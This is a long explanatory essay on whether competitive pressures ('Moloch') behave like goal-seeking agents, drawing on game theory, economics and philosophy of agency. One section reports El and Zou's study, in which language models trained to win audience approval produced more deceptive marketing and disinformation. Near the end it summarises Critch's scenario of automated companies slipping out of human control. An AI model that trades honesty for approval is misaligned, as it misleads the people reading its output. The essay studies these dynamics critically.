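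He imagines having to explain this to a visitor from a better-run world. At first he can only say that nobody wanted to kill the babies and "it's just the way the System ended up, somehow". This is the same explanation as "Moloch did it" without mentioning a god, and it doesn't satisfy the visitor. For most of the chapter, the visitor keeps asking why particular people don't do something else, and a cynical economist answers.

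Yudkowsky sorts her answers under three headings. Sometimes the person who decides isn't the one who benefits. A large study would help settle the question, but scientists become famous for making discoveries and get very little fame for confirming someone else's. Sometimes one person has information that another can't trust. A doctor who raises the alarm sounds much like everyone else with a cause, just as an honest used-car seller sounds like a dishonest one. And sometimes everyone is in a stable arrangement even though a better one would also be stable. Universities hire people who publish in prestigious journals, so scientists send those journals their best work, which keeps the journals prestigious, and neither side can gain by changing on its own.

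This last heading covers the shocks example but not the lake. Yudkowsky isn't surprised when people fail to reach an outcome that each of them would abandon as soon as he could, but he is frustrated when they fail to reach one that everybody would stick to. One remedy for the second failure is a pledge that takes effect only when enough people have made it, as on the fundraising site Kickstarter. Some editorial boards have done roughly this by resigning together and starting a new journal, and the scientists in their field then moved to it. At the lake, a pledge would also need a court to enforce it.

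Yudkowsky calls the headings somewhat arbitrary and admits that he included cognitive biases by sleight of hand. At one point his economist reasons that licensing rules that protect a profession are a case of regulators serving the people they regulate, that this is a commons problem, and that a commons problem is a coordination problem. "Coordination problem" then covers nearly as much as "Moloch" does. The visitor's questions are more useful than the headings because each answer identifies somebody whose situation would have to change. They also show why a single repair might fail. The economist warns donors against rushing to pay for a large study, because doctors who never hear of the result and hospitals that don't publish patient outcomes could keep even a convincing result from having an effect.

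### "Moloch's Bargain" without Moloch

El and Zou's study, released in October 2025, is a good one to restate because it describes exactly how the pressure was applied. They gave two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, product descriptions from Amazon, biographies of political candidates and news articles. The models used these to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A third model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of twenty people with different biographies. Each simulated person read two competing messages, wrote some thoughts about them and picked a favourite.

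El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it, discarded the other message, and trained the model to produce more like the one they kept. Text feedback added the task of predicting what each audience member had thought. They then had each trained model compete against its untrained version on new material, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for deception and other faults.

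The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. It also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. The sales and election pairs combine results from different training runs. The table lists each gain beside the faults from the same run.

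| Task, model and training method | Win rate above 50%, in points | Change in faults |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.26 | deceptive marketing +5.7% |
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 5.93 | deceptive marketing +14.0% |
| Elections, Llama, text feedback | 4.87 | disinformation +26.2%, populism +8.5% |
| Elections, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.41 | disinformation +22.3%, populism +12.5% |
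| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 7.51 | disinformation +188.6%, harmful encouragement +16.3% |

A "6.3% increase in sales" means that the simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch about 56% of the time. The increases in faults are relative, and some started from low rates. Deceptive pitches rose 14.0%, from 2.28% of the total to 2.60%, or from about 23 to about 27 in a test set of 1,024 products. Those figures are averages of three checks, and in two of them the rate was 2.54% both before and after training. The evidence for an increase in Qwen's disinformation is much stronger, with a rise from about 17 posts to about 49.

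The pattern also has exceptions. After training, Llama's social media posts won more approval but contained less disinformation (28.9% less with text feedback). When El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, the models again gained approval, and deceptive marketing and populism again rose on average. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. They conclude that the effect is real but that its strength depends on the audience and the type of fault.

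El and Zou did test one of the trained models on real people, who saw pairs of product descriptions and picked the one that would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained Llama's version 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%, which is very close to the simulated result. This supports using the simulation to predict which sales pitch people prefer, but not what they do once they can check the claims. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when there was no mention of silicone in the product description, and a buyer would presumably discover the real material. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize invented claims that simulated users accept.

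El and Zou trained models to win an audience's approval, and several of the models became less honest. The name "Moloch's Bargain" adds the idea of a race in which each seller deceives because its rivals do. Such a race may well happen, and El and Zou argue that companies have every incentive to train models this way. But in the experiment, no rival retrained its model in response, and no seller had to choose between deceiving customers and going out of business. The training was more like selective breeding than like the lake example, since El and Zou kept the messages that won and threw away the rest.

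The plain version can also hide people. A sentence such as "the models were optimized for audience approval" avoids the metaphor but still omits whoever did the optimizing. El and Zou chose approval as the objective. They told the models to be truthful but didn't reward them for it. Outside a laboratory, a company would make that choice, and it could choose differently. El and Zou suggest checking for faults during training and suppressing them, though they warn that no set of checks will catch everything. Suppliers can also choose what training to allow. OpenAI's system rejected El and Zou's attempt to train one of its models on their election material, but they met no comparable barrier for sales or social media.

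### A god of missing technology

The AI researcher Richard Ngo tested the name in another way, by inventing a rival. His dialogue "Meditations on Mot" opens with Carl telling his friend Allen about the Canaanite god responsible for almost all our suffering. Allen assumes he means Moloch, but Carl means Mot, the god of death and drought, whom he uses to represent the technology people don't have. Carl blames Mot for the suffering of patients with incurable diseases and for the absence of flying cars.

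Allen would like flying cars, but he finds it odd to blame the god Mot for the lack of them. He says no unified force is holding technology back. People start without it and have to work hard to get it. Where something does stand in the way, such as a regulator that stifles research, one can call the problem overregulation without mentioning Mot. Carl agrees and asks why the same reasoning doesn't apply equally to Moloch, the god of missing coordination.

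Allen first answers that failures of coordination can be so blatant that they look like the work of an enemy. Carl replies that people also went for millennia without the wheel. Allen then suggests that coordination is easier to fix, because people "could just agree". Carl calls this an appeal to magic. He says that technology has advanced much faster than government or social trust, and that getting people to agree takes invention too. He considers the limited liability company as important as the steam engine. Getting people to agree also takes years of working out practical details, and protection against despots who would use the new arrangements for themselves.

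By the end, Carl accepts Moloch as a rallying cry but not as a cause that explains "why the world is one way, rather than another". He grants that blaming a god is better than blaming a few wicked people. But a god is still an enemy, and having an enemy leads people to look for a single way to defeat it.

Ngo's argument works well against the idea of a single cause, but less well if it is taken to mean that coordination is merely absent, as flying cars are. An invention like the wheel lasts once it is made, but a pact at the lake breaks down because every owner gains $299 by leaving it. The citizens in the shock example would kill a reformer, and the rats that make no art would outbreed one. These are real pressures against cooperation, and they differ from one another. It seems right to treat them as Allen advises for regulators, by naming the particular obstacle without invoking Moloch.

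One commenter on the dialogue wanted to do almost that but keep the gods, by splitting Mot into smaller ones that people could kill separately. Sopona, the god of smallpox, for example, is more or less dead. Another commenter suspected that people who say "Moloch" often mean some process driven by competition that they haven't thought about in detail. He thought this could be a problem if it led them to assume nobody was coordinating at all. A writer who first looked for existing arrangements would then have to explain why those had failed.

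The most substantial reply accused Ngo of changing the meaning of his terms. He first uses "technology" for things like wheels and vaccines, and later includes companies and constitutions, which are ways of coordinating people. His use of "coordination" shifts too. A market coordinates Alexander's fish farmers effectively in the sense that it shapes what they all do, but it fails in the sense that matters to them, because they end up with an outcome none of them wants. When Carl admires Las Vegas as a feat of coordination, he shows only that many people there are acting together, not that the result is good.

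The same commenter defended giving coordination special importance. Failures of coordination lead to technological ones, he argued, because what people build depends on how they organize themselves. A society that coordinated well would get the technologies its members wanted and avoid the others.

The fish farm example partly supports his claim. Before anyone invented the filter, the thousand owners earned nothing. They could have done better by agreeing to close half the farms, if a closed farm cost nothing to keep. The other five hundred would then have earned $500 each, or $250 for every owner if they shared the money equally. With the filter but no agreement, all the owners earn nothing again, and with both they earn $700 each. So at this lake the invention is worth nothing until the owners can coordinate. But most of the $700 also depends on the filter, which no agreement among the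 owners could have replaced.

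## Testing whether a competition behaves as if it had a goal

Alexander predicts that competitors will keep finding ways past whatever restrains them. That requires competitions to head in some direction, as if they had a goal. Game theorists have an exact test of this for competitions with fixed rules. When a competition passes, competitors with separate aims behave just as they would if an agent with a single aim were directing them. This is the best formal support for the metaphor.

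### One function for all the players

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced the test in a paper of 1996. Imagine assigning a number to every situation the players could be in. The numbers form an exact potential function if, whenever one player changes his action and everyone else stays put, the number changes by exactly what that player gains or loses. In symbols, let *a* be a list of everyone's actions, *a*′ a list that differs from it only in player *i*'s action, and *u*ᵢ player *i*'s payoff. Then φ is a potential function if, for every player and every such pair of lists,

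φ(*a*′) − φ(*a*) = *u*ᵢ(*a*′) − *u*ᵢ(*a*).

A single function has to work for everybody, which makes it hard to find. Steve's profits don't work, because Mike gains $299 and Steve loses $1 when Mike disconnects his filter.

A potential function gives each possible situation a number, like height on a map. When a player changes his action to benefit himself, the number rises by the amount he gains. If the number of possible situations is finite, these moves must eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium. An agent who cared only about raising the potential, and who could change one player's action at a time, would approve of every move the players made.

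### What the lake appears to want

Since an owner always gains $299 by disconnecting his filter, the potential has to rise by 299 with each disconnection. When *k* farms run no filter, it is 299*k*. (Adding a constant would change nothing.)

Adding the polluters' profits to everyone else's gives a total income of *k*(1,000 − *k*) + (1,000 − *k*)(700 − *k*), which simplifies to 700,000 − 700*k*. The total falls by $700 with each disconnection, because one owner gains $299 and the other 999 lose $1 each.

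| Farms without a filter | Potential | Total monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $700,000 |
| 1 | 299 | $699,300 |
| 400 | 119,600 | $420,000 |
| 1,000 | 299,000 | $0 |

Someone who said that the lake wants to be dirty would predict all of this correctly without knowing which owner will turn off his filter first. Yet none of the owners has that goal. Steve wants more money, and he would much rather the other 999 kept their filters on. Nobody wants 299*k* to be large, but it rises with every selfish step until it reaches its maximum.

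The prediction depends on the owners acting one at a time. If all thousand are polluting and 301 of them switch their filters on together, the potential falls by 89,999, even though each of the 301 goes from earning nothing to earning $1.

The potential also doesn't measure harm. If waste stayed beside the farm that produced it, costing the owner $1 and his neighbours nothing, he would still gain $299 by disconnecting his filter, and the potential would still be 299*k*. But total income would be 700,000 + 299*k*, so the owners would be better off without their filters.

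*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) gives the general reason. Any game with finitely many players and actions splits into three parts. The potential part has a potential function, and the harmonic part keeps players cycling through actions. The nonstrategic part affects how much players receive but not what they gain by changing their own actions. At the lake, the dollar an owner loses to each of the other polluters is nonstrategic. The same as-if goal therefore fits a lake where competition ruins everyone and a lake where it benefits them, so anyone who finds such a goal still has to show the damage separately.

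### What a fine does to the goal

If the county fines every owner without a filter $300 a month, disconnecting a filter costs an owner $1 instead of gaining him $299. The potential becomes −*k*, which is highest when nobody pollutes, so the owners reconnect their filters one by one. With a fine of *F* dollars, the potential is (299 − *F*)*k*, so raising the fine from $298 to $300 changes the eventual number of polluters from a thousand to zero.

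An agent who wanted a dirty lake wouldn't stop wanting it over $2. He might give up trying, but he would probably look for another way to get it. The potential doesn't persist in this way, because it only restates what each owner gains by acting. Once the fine changes those gains, the old function no longer describes the lake.

It's also hard to see who would resist the fine in order to keep the lake polluted. If the county repealed it, all the owners would disconnect their filters, and each would go from earning $700 a month to earning nothing. A selfish owner would do best if the fine bound the other 999 and he were exempt, which would earn him an extra $299 a month. So any resistance will come from particular owners, perhaps ones with influence over the rules, and they will have more reason to ask for an exemption than for repeal.

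The lake could still get dirty again. Suppose the cheaper feed that owners might turn to once the county had dealt with the filters saves its user $100 a month, but some of its waste passes through the filter and costs every farm on the lake 50 cents. An owner who adopts it gains $99.50. If *m* owners use it, the potential with the fine in place is −*k* + 99.5*m*, so competition leads to every filter running and every farm using the cheap feed. Each owner then earns 700 + 100 − 500, or $300.

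The cheap feed would have paid just as well before the fine, so the owners aren't adopting it to get round the fine, though it looks like the competition doing so, much as Alexander predicts. Some other options do pay only because of the fine. An owner who could fool the inspector for less than $299 a month, for example, would gain by doing so. In both cases, the goal that stays the same when the rules change is the owner's wish for more money. If there is no cheap feed and the inspector is hard to fool, the fine works.

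### Competitions that go in circles

Many competitions have no potential function. In matching pennies, for example, Ann and Ben each show a coin. If the coins match, Ann wins a dollar from Ben, and if they differ, Ben wins a dollar from Ann.

Both coins start on heads. Ben is losing, so he switches to tails and gains $2. Ann then switches to tails and gains $2. Ben switches back to heads, then Ann does, and each gains another $2. Both coins are now back where they started. A potential function would have risen by 2 four times, so it would have to be 8 higher than before for the same two coin positions, which is impossible. For the same reason, no function can rise, even by varying amounts, every time a player improves their payoff.

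Rock-paper-scissors cycles in the same way, and *Flows and Decompositions of Games* classes both it and matching pennies as purely harmonic. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) describes the players' incentives in such games as "anti-aligned". *Decomposition of games* (2019) notes that matching pennies has only one equilibrium, in which both players choose at random with even odds. A poacher choosing between two shores to avoid a warden is playing much the same game. The poacher and the warden each have a goal, but there is no single goal to attribute to the contest between them.

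An all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins but everybody pays, is closer than coins or poachers to the competitions people blame on Moloch, since countries in an arms race and candidates in an election don't get their money back when they lose. Suppose two firms lobby every month for a contract worth $100, spending in whole dollars. If one spends $40, the other does best to spend $41, and then the first does best to spend $42. This continues until one firm spends $99 and its rival can do no better than to spend nothing. The firm that spent $99 then needs to spend only $1, the rival answers with $2, and the climb starts again. Anyone who watched only the climb would conclude that the auction's goal was to make the firms waste as much as possible.

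Bichler, Legacci and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, measured how close various games come to having a potential. Their score is the size of a game's potential part divided by the combined size of its potential and harmonic parts. Matching pennies scores 0, the prisoner's dilemma, which is the lake with two players, scores 1, and all-pay auctions score very low. When learning algorithms played auctions against each other, they did not settle down in the all-pay auction, but they did in several other kinds. This depends partly on what the bidders know. If only each bidder knows how much the prize is worth to him, an all-pay auction can have a stable outcome that algorithms can learn.

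Bichler and colleagues also generated a million games with random payoffs for each of several sizes. The average score fell as they added players or actions. This suggests that a competition's size is no reason to expect it to have a goal-like direction, but real competitions aren't random, so the result can't show how many of them lack one. A thousand fish farms have a perfect potential because Alexander gave each owner the same two options with the same gain.

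In contests between the lake and the all-pay auction, spending more improves the chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. In a lottery contest, a competitor's chance of winning is his share of the total spending. *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (2023) reports that lottery contests have no exact potential and, if the contestants differ, not even an ordinal potential, which is a function that rises whenever a player gains, though not necessarily by the same amount.

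With identical contestants, the economist Christian Ewerhart found a weaker result. *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests* (2023) describes a function that is highest, given what the others are doing, when a player makes his best possible reply, but that needn't rise when he makes a smaller improvement. An arms race of this kind would behave as if it had a goal only as long as the rivals were alike and always chose their best reply.

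### Rival firms that act like one

Economists had asked a similar question about firms before Monderer and Shapley's paper. A monopolist maximizes profit, and economists often describe a market with very many firms as behaving as if someone were maximizing social welfare. In *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, Slade (1994) asked whether an oligopoly, a market with a few firms large enough to affect one another, also behaves as if an agent were maximizing something. She found the conditions under which it does, and called what is maximized a "fictitious" objective function. She also showed that an equilibrium that isn't a maximum of this function is generally unstable.

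A small invented market shows why "fictitious" is a good word. Two firms sell fish in a town where the price per ton, in dollars, is 120 minus the number of tons they sell between them. Catching the fish costs nothing. If the firms sell *q*₁ and *q*₂ tons, the potential is

120(*q*₁ + *q*₂) − *q*₁² − *q*₂² − *q*₁*q*₂.

The two firms end up maximizing a quantity that nobody in the town has any reason to care about. It is highest when each firm sells 40 tons, which is also where neither can gain by changing its own sales. The price is then $40 a ton, and the firms earn $3,200 between them. Their joint profit would be highest, at $3,600, if they sold 60 tons in all. The combined benefit to buyers and sellers would be highest if they sold 120 tons, at a price of zero.

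The function exists because the firms affect each other equally. Each ton one firm sells lowers the price by $1, so the other would gain $1 less from selling one more ton. In matching pennies the effects are opposed. If Ben switches to tails, Ann has a reason to show tails, but if Ann switches to tails, Ben has a reason to show heads.

Rincón-Zapatero (2024), in *What does a dynamic oligopoly maximize?*, extended Slade's question to firms that extract a resource such as oil over time, each adjusting to how much is left. He proved that a single imaginary owner can always reproduce the behaviour of identical firms, but this owner may need different payoffs, a different degree of patience and a resource that runs down by a different rule. With two firms that affect each other unequally, no such owner exists for some preferences.

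### A crowd and its representative

Macroeconomists have long treated all the consumers in a country as a single consumer. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argued that they should stop. He writes about markets, not potential functions, but several of his objections can also be applied to claims about what Moloch wants.

A group may choose inconsistently even if each of its members chooses consistently. It may choose one bundle of goods over another, then choose the second when it could have had the first, which a textbook consumer never does. Kirman and a co-author showed that total demand can follow almost any pattern even if everyone has the same tastes and nearly the same income. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv found that a representative whose preferences have the same structure as the population's exists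 only under strong restrictions on what individuals want.

Kirman also warned that a representative who matches the crowd today may not match it after a policy change, especially if the policy affects people differently. For example, suppose the lake lies across the county's boundary, and the county can fine only the 500 farms on its own side. The fine for polluting then averages $150 across all the farms. An imaginary owner who faced that average would leave his filter off, since he would still come out $149 ahead. But the 500 owners on the county's side would run their filters, and the other 500 wouldn't.

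His most striking objection is that a representative can prefer one situation to another when everyone represented prefers the reverse. Michael Jerison had constructed an example in 1984, with two consumers whose combined purchases matched those of a single imaginary one. A similar problem arises at the lake if the potential is treated as the owners' collective preference, because it rises from 0 to 299,000 while every owner's income falls from $700 to nothing. The competition may behave as if pollution were its goal, but that is no reason to say the fish farmers want it.

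Economists may also be tempted to credit the representative consumer with more and more intelligence. Spending in the United States reacts less to changes in income than one simple model of a single consumer predicted, and economists tried to fix the model by giving the consumer elaborate foresight. Kirman asks why anybody should care about a consumer with a hundred-year horizon. He points to a model by Richard Clarida in which ordinary people of different ages save for retirement, and their total spending is just as smooth. People who find Moloch very clever could likewise check whether many ordinary people with ordinary plans would produce the same result.

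Kirman thinks crowds can be orderly. He reports a result by Jean-Michel Grandmont that total demand follows an orderly pattern if people's tastes are varied enough, even if they only stay within their budgets and don't maximize anything. So an orderly pattern in a whole market is weak evidence that anyone, real or imaginary, is pursuing a goal.

### What someone who says "wants" has to show

Anyone who says that a competition wants something should be able to name a quantity that other people could measure, and preferably name it before knowing the outcome. Otherwise they can call whatever happened the goal. In El and Zou's study, for example, Llama's social media posts won more approval after training but contained less disinformation, so approval is a better candidate than disinformation for that competition's goal, if it had one.

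He also needs some reason to think that the participants' own moves raise this quantity from any starting point. A long run of increases isn't enough, since the lobbying firms raise their bids nearly a hundred times before one of them drops out. Nobody will have a complete table of payoffs for capitalism or an arms race, but it would still help to ask what each participant gains by his next move and whether his rivals' replies would undo that gain.

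Predicting that the competition will get past a new rule requires more. The speaker has to identify an option that the rule leaves open or makes newly worthwhile, and somebody who would gain by taking it. Alexander does this for his coffee growers, who find a pesticide, and for his slave owner, who gets a drug that replaces sleep. His general forecast about capitalism and democracy holds only if such options keep turning up. They may, but that is a claim about future inventions and who will profit from them, and nobody can calculate a potential for options that nobody has thought of.

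In the lake example, while the rules are fixed and the owners act separately, a speaker can name the quantity and show that every selfish move raises it. That justifies saying that the lake "wants" to be dirty, but only until the county introduces the fine.

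## Testing whether a competition is an agent

A competition can move steadily in one direction without being an agent, just as water runs downhill. An agent must have some picture of the world and use it to get what it wants. Three accounts of agency, two from philosophy and one from computer science, are precise enough to test on the lake example.

None of them limits agency to individual people, so we can't rule out groups. Suppose a company with a manager, an accountant and three directors buys Steve's farm, while the other 999 farms keep their owners. We can ask whether the company is an agent, and whether the competition among the thousand farms is one.

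### Predicting it as if it were a person

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett counts something as an agent if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational being with beliefs and desires. He called this approach the intentional stance. We could also predict what the thing will do from the laws of physics or from what its designer built it to do. To take the intentional stance, we work out what the thing ought to believe, given what it could have learned, and what it ought to want. Then we predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true.

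Suppose the county announces in January that it will start fining polluters $300 a month in June. The company gets the county's letters, so it ought to believe this, and it wants to make money. So we can predict that it will have its filter serviced in May and switch it on in June. We don't need to know whether the manager or the accountant noticed the date, and the prediction would still be good if both of them resigned in March.

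If the competition wanted a dirty lake and had heard the same news, we would expect it to spend those five months fighting the fine. But nobody at the lake has much reason to fight it, since repeal would leave every owner with nothing. We can predict what the farms will do better by treating them as a thousand people who want money than as one agent that wants pollution.

Some markets do better on Dennett's test, which is a matter of degree. Suppose fish traders learn in spring that the autumn catch will be poor. They buy fish now and freeze it to sell later, so the price rises at once and some fish is left in winter. Someone who knew none of the traders could have predicted this by treating the market as a careful housekeeper who expects a shortage and stores food, so this market partly passes the test.

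But a careful housekeeper would also leave young fish in the sea to grow. If nobody owns the sea, crews will catch them anyway, because any fish one crew spares is left for the next boat. If we treat competition as a housekeeper, we predict correctly what happens to fish that somebody owns, but not to fish that nobody owns. The difference is easy to understand once we think about traders and crews instead of a housekeeper.

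### Looking for beliefs and aims inside the group

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit look at how a system is organized. They require an agent to have states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to act on them.

The company meets these conditions fairly easily. Its accounts and water tests represent the world, and its budget sets out its goals. When the accounts show that costs are over budget, the manager has the authority to act.

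A group needs some organization to have a consistent picture of the world. Suppose, for example, that the directors are voting on whether to buy a new feed. They have agreed to buy any that is both legal and profitable, but they disagree about this one.

| | Is it legal? | Is it profitable? | Should we buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
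| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. The board could solve this by voting only on the first two questions and accepting the conclusion that follows from those votes. The company would then buy the feed, although two of its three directors thought it shouldn't. So a company can hold a view that most of its directors reject, and it can act on it because they have agreed to a procedure.

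The thousand owners have no such procedure, and nothing requires their opinions to fit together. The price of fish may represent how scarce fish is, but nothing obvious represents how many filters the industry wants running. If one owner reconnects his filter, he will notice that he is losing $299 a month and disconnect it again. The number of polluters then returns to a thousand, as if something had corrected a mistake, though no one consulted any accounts but the owner's.

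If the owners set up a trade association with a budget and an elected board, the association could meet all three conditions. It would then be an agent in its own right, and the owners might well use it to end the competition.

### Changing what its actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for agency that one could in principle run as an experiment. Roughly, it defines an agent as something that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

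Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it aims right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. If it aims left, its chance is 0.30. If the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four, the two chances swap, so a mouse that has learned about the ice will aim away from where the cheese probably is.

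Kenton and colleagues also check that a system responds because of the effects of its actions. They test this by disconnecting the actions from those effects. If the mouse ended up in a random square no matter what it chose, it would have no reason to choose differently when the cheese moved.

The company passes the test because a fine changes the effect of running without a filter, and the company switches its filter on once it is told about the fine. If the county sent every farm the same bill whether or not it filtered, the bill would give the company no reason to switch the filter on.

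The industry fails the test when a change affects the farms mainly as a group. Suppose that each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake 10 cents a month. Each farm earns $900 if none of them filter and $700 if they all do, so even a single owner of all thousand farms would pollute. If the damage rose to $1, the single owner would switch on every filter, because he would otherwise earn $700,000 a month less. The separate owners know just as much about the damage but would keep polluting, because each would still gain $299 by disconnecting his filter, down from $299.90. The single owner would filter once the damage exceeded 30 cents, but the separate owners would do so only once it exceeded $300.

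The company can pass the test because someone in it is responsible for noticing what affects the whole business and has the power to make the rest of the company respond. A badly organized company might fail. Suppose the company bought 400 of the farms. It would want filters on all of them, since each filter would cost $300 and save its farms $400 in total. But if it paid each farm's manager according to that farm's profit and let him decide whether to run the filter, the managers would disconnect them, as the independent owners did.

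An industry could also be organized to pass the test. If the thousand owners shared their profits equally, disconnecting a filter would cost its owner 70 cents a month, and they would all respond to the damage as a single owner would. But they would no longer be competing over filters. By becoming an agent that served their common interest, they would have escaped the trap that people call Moloch.

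### Where the verdict is arguable

The industry does respond to some changes, since a $300 fine gets all thousand filters running. Whether the industry is one agent or a thousand depends on how we describe the lake. We find a thousand agents if we list each owner's filter and profit separately, but the farms behave like a single agent maximizing the potential function if we record only that function's value and the number of polluters.

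Kenton and colleagues accept that the answer can depend on how the system is described. Their example is a learning program with a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor, which uses those predictions to choose actions. A detailed description of the program contains two agents with different aims, while a coarser one contains a single agent, and they consider both accurate. But their method also merges a person and a robot into one agent if the two share a goal, which they consider a mistake.

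Someone who believes in Moloch can choose a description that makes the lake a single agent. But it would be an odd agent, because it would start to want the filters on as soon as the county introduced the fine.

Kenton and colleagues' treatment of thermostats gives more support to the view that competition is an agent. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would behave as before, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat is an agent when we include the process that created it. They take the same view of most AI systems trained by reward. Once training ends, the system no longer adapts, and only the training process is an agent.

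Now suppose that every farm on the lake follows a fixed rulebook, and that newcomers copy the rulebook of a farm still in business. If the county introduces a fine heavy enough to bankrupt the polluters, their rulebooks disappear with them. The industry has then adapted even though no farm has, so it passes a test that its firms fail. But like natural selection, this process can respond only to what has already happened to some farm, so the industry couldn't service its filters in May to prepare for a fine that starts in June.

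A company staffed entirely by AI systems would raise similar difficulties. According to *a phylogeny of agents*, one could describe it as a market of ideas and goods, as a system that makes predictions, or as a single maximizer. The company could then appear aligned (doing what people want) under one description and misaligned under another.

### Writers who mean it literally

Some writers think that social processes are agents. Valentine, in "We're Already in AI Takeoff" (2022), called them "hypercreatures" and meant it seriously. Jan Kulveit, who co-founded a research group that studies complex systems made up of people and AIs (Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, 2024), has been looking for a mathematical theory of such agents.

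*Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit's edited conversation with the AI model Claude, discusses agents made up of other agents, such as a corporation made up of departments. Kulveit says he has no satisfactory answer yet to what distinguishes a real "superagent" from agents that merely happen to be together. In practice he uses Dennett's test. Claude suggests that it is often useful to treat a corporation or an ant colony as an agent, but probably not a random crowd, and Kulveit agrees. He is interested in cases where it helps to treat both the whole and its parts as agents.

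Kulveit wants a theory that describes the whole and its parts with the same kind of mathematical object. Each could then have its own beliefs and goals, including goals about the other. For example, a corporation might want to make its employees more loyal, or to gain agency by reducing theirs. He compares the current state of the subject with what people knew about conflict and cooperation before game theory. He doesn't think a superagent has to be powerful. In a comment, he says a university's Tea Appreciation Society has some agency, though not much.

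There is a good argument for taking seriously the idea that a competition is an agent. If we refused to call anything an agent when its parts explained what it did, we would have to stop calling people agents. Steve, for example, wants $299 even though no cell in his brain does.

We treat Steve as an agent because predicting him cell by cell is hopeless, but predicting him is easy once we know he wants money. At the lake, we can already predict what will happen from the owners' profits, and adding a larger agent either doesn't improve that prediction or makes it worse. Kulveit's examples from society are mostly organizations that have some means of making decisions, so someone can accept all of them and still doubt that a thousand rivals form an agent.

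Evidence that rivals together form an agent would have to be behavior that is hard to explain by individual incentives or selection, but easy to explain by an agent with its own picture of the world. For example, the farms might make preparations that helped the industry as a whole but cost each owner more than he got back, without any leader or association arranging it. Or people with quite different aims might gradually replace the owners, and the industry might still keep finding new ways to pollute the lake, even when none of the newcomers gained by it. In a political movement, one could look for changes in doctrine that protected it from a threat its members hadn't heard of, and that came before the threat had eliminated any rival version.

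Kulveit sets a lower standard, because he only asks whether it makes sense to model a collective as an agent. The market that stores frozen fish might meet that standard, as long as nobody uses the model to predict what happens to fish in the sea.

### Persistence without an agent

People may talk about competitions as agents mainly because some competitions are so hard to stop. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) offers a way to describe this persistence without assuming that the competition is itself an agent. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out its steps.

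Critch's everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and he catches up, so the process is robust. The people at the front choose the route, but they may change along the way, so it doesn't much matter who leads. If you want to keep one person away, it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going.

His main example is a future economy. In one version, companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies begin trading mainly with one another and form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. Regulators lose track of what the companies are doing. By the time people realize that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, they can't stop the companies, which use up things people need, such as farmland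 and drinking water.

Critch then changes who does what. In another version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In a third, banks automate themselves to keep up, whereas in the original the companies stop using banks. The ending is the same each time because, in Critch's account, competition keeps pushing towards faster production. He describes this pressure as a control loop, a mechanism that keeps a process on course.

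Critch writes that the pressure doesn't "care" which version happens, but he puts the word in quotation marks and says we shouldn't anthropomorphize these processes. He thinks calling them agents would cause more confusion than it's worth. For anyone who wants to do so anyway, he suggests informally defining such an agent as one that runs across several "host agents" and tends to keep working when somebody interferes with one of them. The polluted lake would easily qualify, since it stays dirty if one owner reconnects his filter. But this definition doesn't require an agent to represent the world, so meeting it wouldn't show that the lake could plan or be deceived.

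He also lists *Meditations on Moloch*, with slight hesitation, among the successes of agent-agnostic thinking. He reads Alexander as asking who keeps a hated system going and answering rhetorically, without identifying any particular agent.

Critch compares two explanations of the disaster in his stories. In the first, many agents each played a significant part and none was primarily responsible. In the second, competitive pressure produced processes that gradually excluded people from control. He considers the two compatible, like chemical and biological descriptions of a body, but they suggest different remedies. The first suggests giving every agent a stronger preference for human survival, and the second suggests reducing the pressure or finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. He thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary.

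In a comment, tkgilbert explains "agent-agnostic" in terms of roles, such as producer and consumer. To understand an agent-agnostic process, asking whether a market has monopolies, unions or effective regulation helps more than asking what a particular firm may do.

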